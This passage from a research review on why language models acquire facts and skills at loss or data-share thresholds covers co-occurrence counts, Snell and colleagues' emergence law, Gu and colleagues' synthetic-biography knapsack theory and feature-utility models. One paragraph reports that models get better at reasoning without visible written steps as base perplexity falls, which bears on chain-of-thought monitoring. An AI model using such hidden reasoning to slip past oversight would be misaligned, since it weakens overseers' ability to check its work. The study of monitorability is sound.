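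In English, the cutoff classified 82 percent of facts correctly, and its errors were mostly in the opposite direction. Only 7 of the roughly 215 errors were facts recalled below the cutoff. The other 200 or so were facts the model failed to recall despite at least 108 co-occurrences each. Accuracy in English barely improved after 209 billion tokens, although the model went on to see about eight times as much text, so more exposures of the same kind did little for the facts it still lacked. Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompt may have caused some of these failures.

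### What the counts leave out

Two names can co-occur in a sequence that doesn't say how they are related, and a text can state the fact using only pronouns. Exposures also differ in how useful they are. Gottesman and colleagues found that, among facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences, the model did better on those for which the text more often named both entities explicitly.

Names also have other uses. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) gives the example of company headquarters. With the same number of co-occurrences, a model may recall Nvidia's more easily than Apple's, because "Apple" appears in so many unrelated contexts. The paper adjusts for this with

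I(s, o) = P(s, o) · log[P(s, o) / (P(s)P(o))]

where each P is the share of paragraphs containing the subject, the object or both. Suppose each company appears with its city in one paragraph per million, and each city appears in one per 10,000. If "Apple" appears in one paragraph per 1,000 and "Nvidia" in one per 100,000, Nvidia's score is three times as high. Across four models of 1.1 billion to 13 billion parameters, co-occurrence alone explained 68 to 75 percent of the variation in accuracy. The adjusted score explained 78 to 84 percent, and including model size raised this to between 84 and 86 percent.

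Frequent facts may be easier for reasons unrelated to memory. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that nanochat, a small open model, was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. But accuracy also rose with frequency when the model was given a passage of supporting text and no longer had to rely on memory. In other studies too, part of the effect may come from familiar words being easier to produce. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require pretraining models again on altered data. Experiments that control the number of exposures can test causation on a smaller scale.

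It is also uncertain how far this applies to skills. On eight commonsense relations, such as the color of a fruit's skin, Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.42 between co-occurrence and causality. They point out that a model can learn what a historian is from many passages that never contain the phrase "researching history". Examples that teach arithmetic are even harder to count, since any sum that involves carrying a 1 could help a model learn to carry, whatever numbers it contains.

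## Comparing models at equal pretraining loss and after fine-tuning

Counting exposures is practical for facts but not for skills such as solving word problems, because a model could learn a skill from too many different passages. Researchers can instead check whether a skill appears at the same pretraining loss in models of different sizes. They can also fine-tune a model that fails at a task and see whether it then succeeds.

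### Skills that appear at the same loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion to 3 trillion tokens each. All three used the same architecture, tokenization and mixture of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, the researchers tested a checkpoint on 12 tasks. They also trained 28 smaller models, from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens.

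On each task, scores from checkpoints of all sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against loss, but on most tasks they did not when plotted against training compute. On eight tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar set of Chinese exams), GSM8K (math word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. A loss of 2.2 is a perplexity of about 9, which means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones.

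The evidence for this threshold is limited. All 28 smaller models stayed near chance on the four tasks, so only the three large training runs show the change. The four tasks also cover only two types of task, exams and word problems, each in two languages. Du and colleagues found that scores followed loss in the LLaMA and Pythia families too, apart from the first tenth of training for the largest LLaMA model. But they could not check the threshold in either family, because even the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers did not publish the necessary curves.

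### Metrics and answer formats

When Du and colleagues repeated the MMLU and C-Eval tests with continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option also started to rise only below a threshold loss. The Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options (lower is better), improved earlier, but a model can improve it without learning anything about the questions. With four options, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75. The models did not get below 0.75 until their loss reached the threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring alone does not explain the change on these exams.

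The continuous metrics covered only the exams, not the word problems. GSM8K gives credit only for the exact final answer, so smooth improvement in each reasoning step could still explain the jump.

Another possible weakness of the exams is that the model has to answer with a letter. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes the training of a family of small language models, uses multiple-choice questions for final results but tracks early training with cloze questions, which compare the probabilities of the answers themselves without listing them as options. A model might know an answer before it can match that answer to a letter.

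Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found that starting an answer can be a separate skill from continuing it. They trained a 2.4-million-parameter transformer on interleaved sequences of points. Each sequence follows its own rule, which the model must infer from context, and a label shows which sequence is resuming. The model must predict the first resumed point from the label alone, but for later points it can also use the points it has just seen.

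Error on the later points fell early in training, while error on the first point stayed flat and then dropped sharply. The drop came at around 15 million training examples when there was one earlier sequence to recall and around 25 million when there were five. When Daniels and colleagues swapped the label for that of another sequence, the trained model got the first point wrong but predicted the later ones about as well as before, so it evidently used different mechanisms for the first and later points. Similarly, OLMo checkpoints on a translation task showed that the model could continue an answer before it could reliably start one.

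An MMLU answer is a single letter, so the test measures only the start of an answer. Part of the MMLU threshold may therefore reflect how models begin an answer rather than what they know. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the beginning.

### A threshold in loss still allows a minimum size

If a small model trained for longer can match a larger one trained for less time, then these skills do not appear at a fixed number of parameters or tokens. Outside these experiments, LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. Du and colleagues attribute this to more training tokens and better-filtered data.

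The result is also evidence against a pure exposure threshold. The models all trained on the same data mixture, and a larger model reaches a given loss after fewer tokens. At that loss, it has therefore seen fewer examples of every kind, including whichever ones teach it to answer exam questions.

However, a minimum size may still exist. In the scaling law L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β, extra data can shrink only the last term. If a skill requires the loss to fall to η, then a model needs more than

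N_min = (A / (η − L₀))^(1/α)

parameters, however much text it trains on. The same argument gives a minimum amount of data. With the Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the trade-off between the two looks like this:

| Model size, relative to the minimum | Data needed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | no amount is enough |
| 2 | about 260 times |
| 10 | about 9 times |
| 100 | about 2.3 times |

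If a developer trained a family of models on ten times the minimum amount of data, the skill would appear at about nine times the minimum size. The exact figures are right only if the scaling law holds far outside the range in which anyone has fitted it.

A shared threshold in loss is also compatible with all three explanations for emergence. In the quantization model, networks learn skills roughly in order of frequency, so a network's loss determines how many skills it has. Two networks with the same loss would have the same skills, even if one ran short of parameters and the other ran short of data or training steps. A plot of skill against loss therefore can't show which of these limited a network. Three training runs also can't show how much a skill varies between runs with the same model size and data mixture.

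### Equal loss without equal ability

Loss still predicts a good deal about what current models can do. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models got better at reasoning without writing out intermediate steps as the perplexity of the base model, which has finished pretraining but had no further training, fell. The blogger draganover collected further evidence of a strong correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026). However, loss can closely predict ability without there being a threshold.

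Wang and colleagues also found that some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, may be one example. Looping adds sequential steps without adding parameters, so it could relax the limit that depth places on a single pass even if perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, according to press reports that draganover cites. Du and colleagues held the architecture fixed and acknowledge that their result may not carry over to very different designs.

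Training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, further weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability. Pachocki describes such methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces, but they can add a lot to what a model can do. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure the overall ability of open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same base perplexity, scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. The estimate was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data. So roughly half of the recent progress in these models came from improvements that base perplexity doesn't capture.

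The training data matter too. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, compared two versions of the OpenLLaMA models that differ only in their training text. They measured both versions' loss on the same held-out text from C4, a collection of web pages. On both MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the second version began to score above chance at a higher C4 loss than the first. Snell and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the second version's training data were better. Its training text may also resemble C4 less, which would raise its C4 loss without making it less capable.

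Finally, an average can hide an important error. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares a string of zeros with an otherwise identical string that ends in a 1. As the strings get longer, their perplexities get closer, although a copy is correct only if that last digit is right. Similarly, two models could have nearly equal losses while only one has a skill that affects a small share of tokens.

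### Fine-tuning moves the threshold to weaker models

Snell and colleagues worked mainly with checkpoints of the first OpenLLaMA series, which has models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested the models on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. With only a few worked examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed at or near chance on all four tasks throughout training, while the two larger models rose above chance before training ended. Each task's threshold came at about the same loss in every model size, which confirms the finding of Du and colleagues in a separate family of models.

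The researchers then fine-tuned the checkpoints on each task. Scores still stayed flat until loss fell to a threshold and then improved, but the threshold was now higher, so weaker models could do the task. At equal loss, the shift was the same for all three model sizes. More fine-tuning examples raised the threshold further. With the full set of examples on CoLA, even the weakest checkpoint's loss was below it.

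Fine-tuning also produced small gains below the threshold, which Snell and colleagues attribute mostly to models learning trivial things, such as which answers are common. On GSM8K, a model that always gives the most frequent answer in the training set scores 2.6 percent. A small gain after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to show that a model has acquired the skill.

### The emergence law

Snell and colleagues used this shift to predict when larger models would succeed without fine-tuning. They describe a model's score as

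score = c + s · max(E − L, 0)

Here L is the pretraining loss, c is the score at chance, s is the slope of the improvement, and E is the threshold loss. They then let the threshold depend on *n*, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(n) = E₀ + k · (ln n)^γ

This second formula is their emergence law. They fit all the unknowns together to the scores of fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, giving more weight to runs with few examples. To predict the threshold without fine-tuning, they set *n* to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. With made-up values of E₀ = 1.8, k = 0.01 and γ = 2, the threshold would be a loss of 2.53 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and 2.19 after 500. Extending the curve to a prompt with five examples gives 1.83.

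They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. They left out the later checkpoints to see how early they could make a successful prediction. The last column compares the training compute of the first model past the threshold with that of the strongest model in the earliest successful fit.

| Task | Error in threshold loss, all 3-billion-parameter checkpoints | How far ahead, in compute |
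|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times |

These are good predictions, but the method is fragile. Leaving out just the last checkpoint raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985. Leaving out the two smallest sets of fine-tuning examples raised the error on CoLA to 0.634.

Even an error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16 percent. The emergence law put the threshold at a loss about 0.15 lower than that of the largest model. Snell and colleagues calculate that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on. Their estimate is nearly five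 times the size of the largest model. At that rate, an error of 0.1 would change the predicted number of parameters by a factor of between two and three.

### Does success after fine-tuning show that the model had enough capacity?

Success after fine-tuning rules out an expressive limit, but the storage limit and capacity allocation are harder to rule out. The network may have lacked room for the skill alongside everything else in its original training mixture, and then learned it during fine-tuning by overwriting something else. Scores on the new task don't measure that loss.

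A lack of stored facts seems unlikely to explain failure on MMLU. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the models on MMLU's test questions and scored them on its separate validation questions. One set of exam questions teaches few of the facts needed to answer another, so a model that improved had probably stored most of those facts during pretraining. The argument is weaker for GSM8K, because practice problems teach methods that also work on new problems.

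Rank-1 LoRA, a very restricted form of fine-tuning, moved the MMLU threshold about as far as full fine-tuning did. LoRA freezes the model and trains small adapters that correct its weight matrices. At rank 1, each correction is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A change this small probably did not need to displace much of what the network had already learned to make room for the skill. But it could still have done some damage, since the corrections affect how the model processes every input.

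Changing the prompt did not have the same effect. Prefix tuning trains a few vectors that come before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It improved models that were already past the MMLU threshold but did not move the threshold. Giving five worked examples instead of none made no meaningful difference. Five examples show the answer format clearly, so this is further evidence that format alone does not explain the threshold. Snell and colleagues leave open whether hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt would move it.

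They also leave open why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might bring out a skill the model already has, or speed up an internal change that longer pretraining would eventually have caused. In either case, the model did not fail because it was too small. The 3-billion-parameter series also supports this, since early checkpoints failed with limited fine-tuning data while later ones succeeded. The network was the same size throughout, so the difference must have come from the additional training and data.

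Capacity allocation remains a serious possibility, since fine-tuning changes which skills are worth devoting capacity to. Snell and colleagues cite work in which increasing the share of domain-specific text near the end of pretraining improved scores even on emergent tasks. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning on many tasks at once, with limited data, often does little to improve a model's general abilities. The tasks may compete for capacity, or each may have had too few examples.

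Researchers could find out by mixing the original pretraining text into the fine-tuning data and tracking the loss on that text. If the model learned the task and its loss on the original text did not rise, it had room for both. They could then resume training on the original data mixture. If the model had only been stuck on a plateau, it should keep the skill, because the skill now helps it predict some of the text. If the skill's share of the data was below an allocation threshold, more common material should gradually displace the skill.

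## Experiments that add synthetic facts to pretraining data

Researchers who invent facts and mix them into the training text know how many times a model was trained on each one. They can also change a fact's share of the data while holding its number of exposures constant. Gu and colleagues used this method to test whether models fail to learn facts that make up too little of their training data.

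They used invented biographies much like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. Each was five sentences long, about 100 tokens, and the wording and order of the sentences changed every time it appeared. They mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text too large for any run to finish one pass, and trained Pythia models on the mixture. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and required an exact match, which guessing achieves 0.44 percent of the time.

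### Jumps with model size and mixing ratio

In the first experiment, models with 14 million to 410 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies. At each mixing ratio from 0.1 to 0.4, the smaller models recalled almost nothing, and accuracy rose quickly to more than 60 percent once model size passed a threshold. The threshold was lower at higher mixing ratios.

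Accuracy also jumped when Gu and colleagues kept the size at 70 million parameters and raised the mixing ratio. These are averages over three random seeds:

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 0.35 | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 0.40 | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 0.45 | 58.1% | 3.1 |

A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies scored near zero at ratios up to 0.3 and 80 percent at 0.4. The jumps also appeared in validation loss, so exact-match scoring did not create them. Results differed little between seeds, which suggests that the random starting weights had little effect on whether a run succeeded.

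Gu and colleagues saw a similar jump as the mixing ratio rose in models of 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but this is weaker evidence about capacity. To save computing time, they trained the largest model on only 1 billion tokens with 10,000 biographies. Those biographies would fill a tiny fraction of the model's storage, so a shortage of exposures is a more likely cause in that case.

### Three thousand exposures without learning

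In runs of equal length, a lower mixing ratio also means fewer exposures to each biography, so the jumps in accuracy at higher mixing ratios could come from an exposure threshold. To check, Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-parameter run at a ratio of 0.2 to 512 billion tokens, 16 times the original length. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. At a ratio of 0.4, about 400 exposures were enough for 40 percent accuracy.

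They also varied the ratio while keeping the number of exposures the same:

| Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | about 400 | 39.7% |
| 0.8 | 16 billion | about 400 | 87.1% |

These results rule out a pure exposure threshold for this task. They also rule out an expressive limit and a storage limit, because the same network recalled 87 percent of the facts when they made up most of its data. The facts contain about 15 million bits, and a network of this size can store about 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

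The corresponding test on the 410-million-parameter model is weaker. Gu and colleagues extended that run only fourfold at a ratio of 0.2, so the model saw each biography about 200 times. It also stayed near zero, but 200 exposures may have been too few.

Training time confirms that the required number of exposures is not fixed. If it were, the number of training steps would be proportional to 1/r, where r is the mixing ratio. A ratio of 0.3 would then take 1.33 times as many steps as 0.4, and a ratio of 0.25 would take 1.6 times as many. Gu and colleagues measured how many steps the 70-million-parameter model took to reach 40 percent accuracy and fitted an exponential curve in 1/r to the results for ratios of 0.3 and above. On that curve, a ratio of 0.3 takes about 3.5 times as many steps as 0.4, and a ratio of 0.25 takes nearly 10 times as many. At 0.25, the model actually took more than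 twice as many steps as the curve predicted.

Besides limited capacity, forgetting could explain why a fact's share of the data matters more than its count. Training on web text might erase part of what a model has learned about a person before that person appears again, so learning would accumulate only if exposures came close enough together. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that fitted a forgetting curve and conjectured, for this reason, that a fact must appear with some minimum frequency to be learned.

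Their own tests with different batch sizes provide some evidence against it. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 sequences cuts the number of updates between exposures to a quarter, so larger batches should have helped if each update erased a fixed amount. But the results hardly changed, and smaller batches did slightly better at the two higher ratios. Forgetting could still depend on the amount of web text rather than the number of updates.

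### The knapsack theory

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by treating a fully trained model as the one with the lowest possible loss for the number of bits it can store. Training on facts alone is the simplest case. Suppose each fact determines a share p of the model's predictions, and measure loss in bits. Storing one bit of information about a fact lowers the loss on those predictions by one bit, so it lowers the average loss by p. If all the facts are equally common, every stored bit is worth the same, and a model that can store M bits has a loss of

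F(M) = C + p · max(H − M, 0)

where H is the total information in the facts and C is the loss that remains once the model has stored them all. A model twice as large stores twice as many facts, until it has them all, so there is no threshold.

Using more bits to model web text has diminishing returns, because a few common patterns account for much of the reduction in loss. Suppose the lowest possible loss on web text with m bits is a constant plus A·m^−α, as in a scaling law. One more bit then lowers that loss by about αA·m^−(α+1), which shrinks as m grows.

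In a mixture, the total loss weights biographies by r and web text by 1 − r. Another bit is therefore worth

- r·p if the model spends it on biographies
- (1 − r)·αA·m^−(α+1) if the model spends it on web text.

The first bits are worth far more on web text, so the best allocation starts there. Biographies become worth storing only when the value of another bit of web text has dropped to r·p. Setting the two values equal gives the capacity at which this happens:

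M* = [(1 − r)·αA / (r·p)]^(1/(α+1))

A model with less capacity than M* stores no biographies. Above M*, each additional bit of capacity goes to biographies until the model has stored them all, at M* + H. The number of stored biographies rises steeply but continuously. It looks like a jump when H is small compared with M* and the tested model sizes are far apart.

For a model of fixed capacity M, solving the same equation for a small r gives the critical mixing ratio:

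r* ≈ αA / (p·M^(α+1))

This is a power law in model size. It also implies that a model learns a fact only if the fact's frequency in the whole mixture, r·p, exceeds a threshold proportional to M^−(α+1). The quantization model described earlier gives the same exponent, because it also assigns capacity to whatever helps with the most predictions.

### A worked example

With 320,000 biographies of 100 tokens each, a given fact comes up once in every 32 million tokens of biography text. Storing another million bits of facts therefore lowers the loss on that text by about 0.03 bits per token. Suppose a model can store 100 million bits and uses them all for web text, and that another million bits would lower its web loss by 0.01. (The web figure is made up, as is the exponent, α = 0.3.) Weighting each gain by its share of the data gives:

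| Mixing ratio | Gain from a million bits of biographies | Gain from a million bits of web text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0030 | 0.0090 |
| 0.20 | 0.0060 | 0.0080 |
| 0.25 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| 0.30 | 0.0090 | 0.0070 |

The threshold is 0.25. At a ratio of 0.3, moving capacity from web text to biographies is worthwhile until only 82 million bits remain for web text. That would free 18 million bits, more than the roughly 15 million needed for the facts, so the model stores them all. Doubling the model's capacity would lower the threshold to about 0.12.

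With the ratio fixed at 0.2, a model would begin storing biographies at about 125 million bits of capacity and would store all of them by about 140 million. An experimenter who tested one model at 100 million bits and another at 200 million would see accuracy rise from zero to nearly perfect.

In the experiment, accuracy in the 70-million-parameter models rose more slowly with the mixing ratio than the theory predicts, reaching only 58 percent at a ratio of 0.45. The theory assumes unlimited training, which may explain most of the difference. With longer training, for example, the model at a ratio of 0.3 did reach 40 percent.

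### How well does the power law hold?

To test the power law, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with widely varying frequencies and mixed them into web text at a ratio of 0.01. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80 percent. This threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory predicts an exponent of 1.283, based on how loss on web text fell with model size. A model ten times larger can therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer by the measured exponent, or 19 times rarer by the predicted one.

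The main experiments fit the power law less well. The 70-million-parameter model's threshold lay between ratios of 0.25 and 0.3, at which each biography appears once every 107 million to 128 million tokens. The 410-million-parameter model's threshold lay between 0.3 and 0.4, or once every 320 million to 427 million tokens. The larger model could therefore learn biographies that were only 2.5 to 4 times rarer, whereas an exponent of 1.283 predicts almost 10 times. But near its threshold, the larger model had seen each biography only 75 to 100 times, compared with 250 to 300 for the smaller model, so too few exposures may have contributed to its failures.

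Gu and colleagues also looked for the power law in released models, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a fact appears in training data. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, but the slope differed between families. When they used a fit to 30 models to estimate the size of GPT-4, the 95 percent interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters, evidently because real models scatter widely around the fitted line.

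### Does it matter what the other text is?

According to the knapsack theory, other text keeps a model from storing facts only if learning that text lowers the loss. An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li helps to test this. They took one eighth of the training tokens from biographies that the model saw repeatedly and drew the rest from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or never. The model could learn almost nothing useful about those people. Even with 100 exposures to each repeated biography, it stored only about one twentieth as much useful information as it did without the extra text.

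Unlike in the web-text experiment, longer training at the same ratio largely solved the problem. Compared with 100 exposures and no extra text, storage was 3 times lower after 300 exposures and 1.3 times lower after 1,000. So the extra biographies appear to have slowed learning without permanently making the useful facts less worthwhile to store. Web text has far more patterns to learn, and these can keep taking up capacity however long training lasts.

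When the extra text instead repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, it did no harm. Those facts take up very little capacity, and the model can learn them quickly. Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography also helped. At 100 exposures, it reduced the loss of storage from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The share of useful text was the same, so that share alone does not determine how much a model learns from the useful text.

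### Teaching more by including fewer facts

The theory implies that removing facts can increase the number a model learns, because the ones that remain appear more often. Gu and colleagues tested this on a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies, a mixing ratio of 0.2 and 32 billion training tokens. They kept a random subset of the biographies and repeated it to fill the same share of the data:

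| Biographies kept | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | about 200 | 23.5% |
| 640,000 | about 100 | 37.5% |
| 720,000 | about 89 | 39.8% |
| 800,000 | about 80 | 1.2% |
| 1,280,000 | about 50 | 0.4% |

The scores appear to cover all 1.28 million people, including those whose biographies Gu and colleagues removed. If so, the model trained on 320,000 biographies could score little more than 25 percent, and it recalled more than 90 percent of the facts it saw. The model trained on 720,000 recalled about 70 percent of the facts it saw. Adding another 80,000 biographies to that set reduced recall to almost nothing.

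An exposure threshold between 80 and 89 would explain this table equally well, but not the longer run on the full set, where accuracy was still near zero after about 200 exposures.

If the biographies compete with web text for capacity, a model that doesn't learn them should be slightly better at web text. But the runs with 720,000 and 800,000 biographies had almost identical losses on web text, 2.687 and 2.688. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the learned facts would take up less than 3 percent of the model's capacity, so the expected difference is small.

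Gu and colleagues also tested stating the facts more briefly. They continued training a partly trained 410-million-parameter model on real Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people. To the full texts they added compact entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the overall mixing ratio at 0.1. When the entries had a tenth as many tokens as the original texts, each fact appeared about twice as often, and the model learned four times as many birth dates. When they had three tenths as many, each fact appeared about three times as often, and the model learned roughly 20 times as many. Such large gains from a modest increase in frequency would be expected near a threshold.

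Carefully choosing which facts to remove from the training data can also help a model memorize more of them. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) used training loss to select data with fewer facts that appeared at more even frequencies. On Wikipedia text, this allowed a 110-million-parameter model to memorize 1.3 times as many facts as standard training did. The model matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset, so comparing model sizes on the full dataset would have greatly overstated the size required.

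### Thresholds for procedures

Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when they tested a simple mathematical skill instead of biographies. In a collection of math web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, then mixed the collection with general web text. Accuracy on new problems stayed low and then rose sharply as either model size or the collection's share of the training data increased.

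The models did more than recall answers. There are 99 million possible problems, and a typical run at a ratio of 0.4 included fewer than 3.5 million of them, but the model still got 60 percent of random problems right. The task of finding the largest of 30 numbers gave similar thresholds, and a 70-million-parameter model reached 60 percent accuracy on it after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples.

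*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a threshold in a task that is partly recall and partly calculation. Small models were trained on a mixture of web text and synthetic comparisons of countries, such as which has the larger area. They first relied on a shortcut based on frequency, then on one based on position, and only then learned the correct method. When the mixture contained too few comparisons, they never learned it.

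These results extend the thresholds beyond facts, but their cause is less certain here. No one knows how many bits a model needs to store a procedure like finding a slope, so the theory cannot predict the threshold. Gu and colleagues also report results with many more exposures only for biographies. A model that failed to learn slopes could have been on a long plateau and might have learned them with more training at the same ratio.

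### A gradual curve in 360-million-parameter models

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found no comparable threshold when they added invented facts to web text. They mainly studied whether a fact learned in one language helps a model answer in another. To check their materials, they first trained 360-million-parameter models in a single language and varied the number of exposures. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and leveled off near 1,000. In English, it rose from 34 percent with no exposures to 96 percent.

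These facts made up less than 1 percent of the training data, whereas the biographies in the 3,000-exposure test made up a fifth. The low mixing ratio did not necessarily make the facts harder to learn, because there were only 2,048 of them, each in documents of about 20 tokens, so each could still appear often. In a run of about 7.2 billion tokens, a fact with 300 exposures appears once every 24 million tokens, compared with once every 160 million for a biography in the 3,000-exposure test.

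The thresholds in the two studies may therefore be compatible. In the experiment that removed biographies, the 410-million-parameter model learned facts that appeared once every 360 million tokens but not those that appeared once every 400 million. A fact that common would appear roughly 20 times in a run by Gaber and colleagues. If the same threshold applied to their slightly smaller model, nearly all of the curve would lie above it, and the rise up to 300 exposures would show how quickly a model learns facts that are common enough for it to store.

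The studies also differ in other ways that could make the curve gradual:

- **Amount of information.** The 2,048 facts take up a negligible part of a 360-million-parameter model, so it did not have to give up much else to store them.
- **Test format.** Gaber and colleagues used questions with four options, which a model can often answer with partial knowledge. On a second set of facts, about people with common names, accuracy was already 60 percent with no exposures. Gu and colleagues required an exact match.
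- **Variety of wording.** They wrote 200 to 300 different short texts for each fact, while Gu and colleagues used five sentence templates for each attribute. More varied wording may make each exposure more useful.
- **Averaging.** As in the quantization model, a smooth average could hide many separate jumps. The synthetic biographies were much more alike, so the model may have learned them at about the same point.

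*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) also found that recall rose gradually with exposure, but at much lower counts. Models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose between about 10 and 100 exposures. Training with 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers increased the number of exposures needed on synthetic data by a factor of about 1.3, although the final validation loss differed by less than 1 percent.

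Gaber and colleagues kept the length of training fixed, so facts with more exposures also made up a larger share of the data, and their curve cannot show whether the count or the share mattered. An experimenter could find out by spreading the same 100 exposures over ten times as much web text, so that each fact appeared once every 720 million tokens instead of once every 72 million. If only the count mattered, accuracy would stay about the same, but under the knapsack theory it would fall almost to the level of a model that had never seen the facts.

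## Experiments that add rare tasks to pretraining data

Huang and colleagues added small tasks, rather than facts, to pretraining data to find out why larger models learn tasks that smaller models could represent but do not learn. A model can only memorize an invented birth date, but it can learn a task from some examples and apply it to others. They argue that common tasks take up most of a small network's neurons, and that training on common tasks erases what the network has begun to learn about rare ones.

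### Loss that a small model cannot reach

Under the scaling law, a small model with N parameters cannot reach a loss below L₀ + A/N^α, even with unlimited data. A sufficiently large model can get below that level with a limited amount of data.

The Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.34 for model size and β = 0.28 for data, can be used to estimate how large a small model must be to match a larger one by training on more data. For a fixed amount of compute, loss is lowest when the data term, B/D^β, is α/β, or about 1.2, times the size term, A/N^α. The large model's loss then exceeds L₀ by about 2.2 times its size term. A small model with unlimited data has no data term, so its loss exceeds L₀ only by its own size term. The two losses are equal when the large model has about ten times as many parameters. By this calculation, a 1-billion-parameter model with unlimited data could match a compute-efficient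 model with 10 billion parameters but not one with 20 billion.

Huang and colleagues concede that power laws may not hold out to infinite data, which weakens their argument. Some evidence does suggest that small models reach a floor in loss. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, about 17,000 tokens per parameter. The model could not reach a low loss on both languages at once, whatever the proportions of the mixture. However, this result is not evidence for the power law used to estimate where the floor is.

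### Ranking features by utility

To find out which tasks a small model leaves out, Huang and colleagues analyzed a network simple enough to solve exactly. Each task is a regression problem in which the network computes several outputs from a list of random numbers. Each output depends on one direction in the input, which I will call a feature. A feature's strength is how much the task's loss falls when the network keeps that feature. All tasks share one hidden layer of N neurons, which has room for N features, and no two tasks use the same feature.

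The utility of a feature is the frequency of its task times its strength. Huang and colleagues prove that a network reaches the lowest possible loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility. This is much like the knapsack account of facts, except that the limited capacity is counted in neurons instead of bits.

Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the examples and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 5 percent and has a single feature of strength 1.

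| Rank | Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 | 0.038 |

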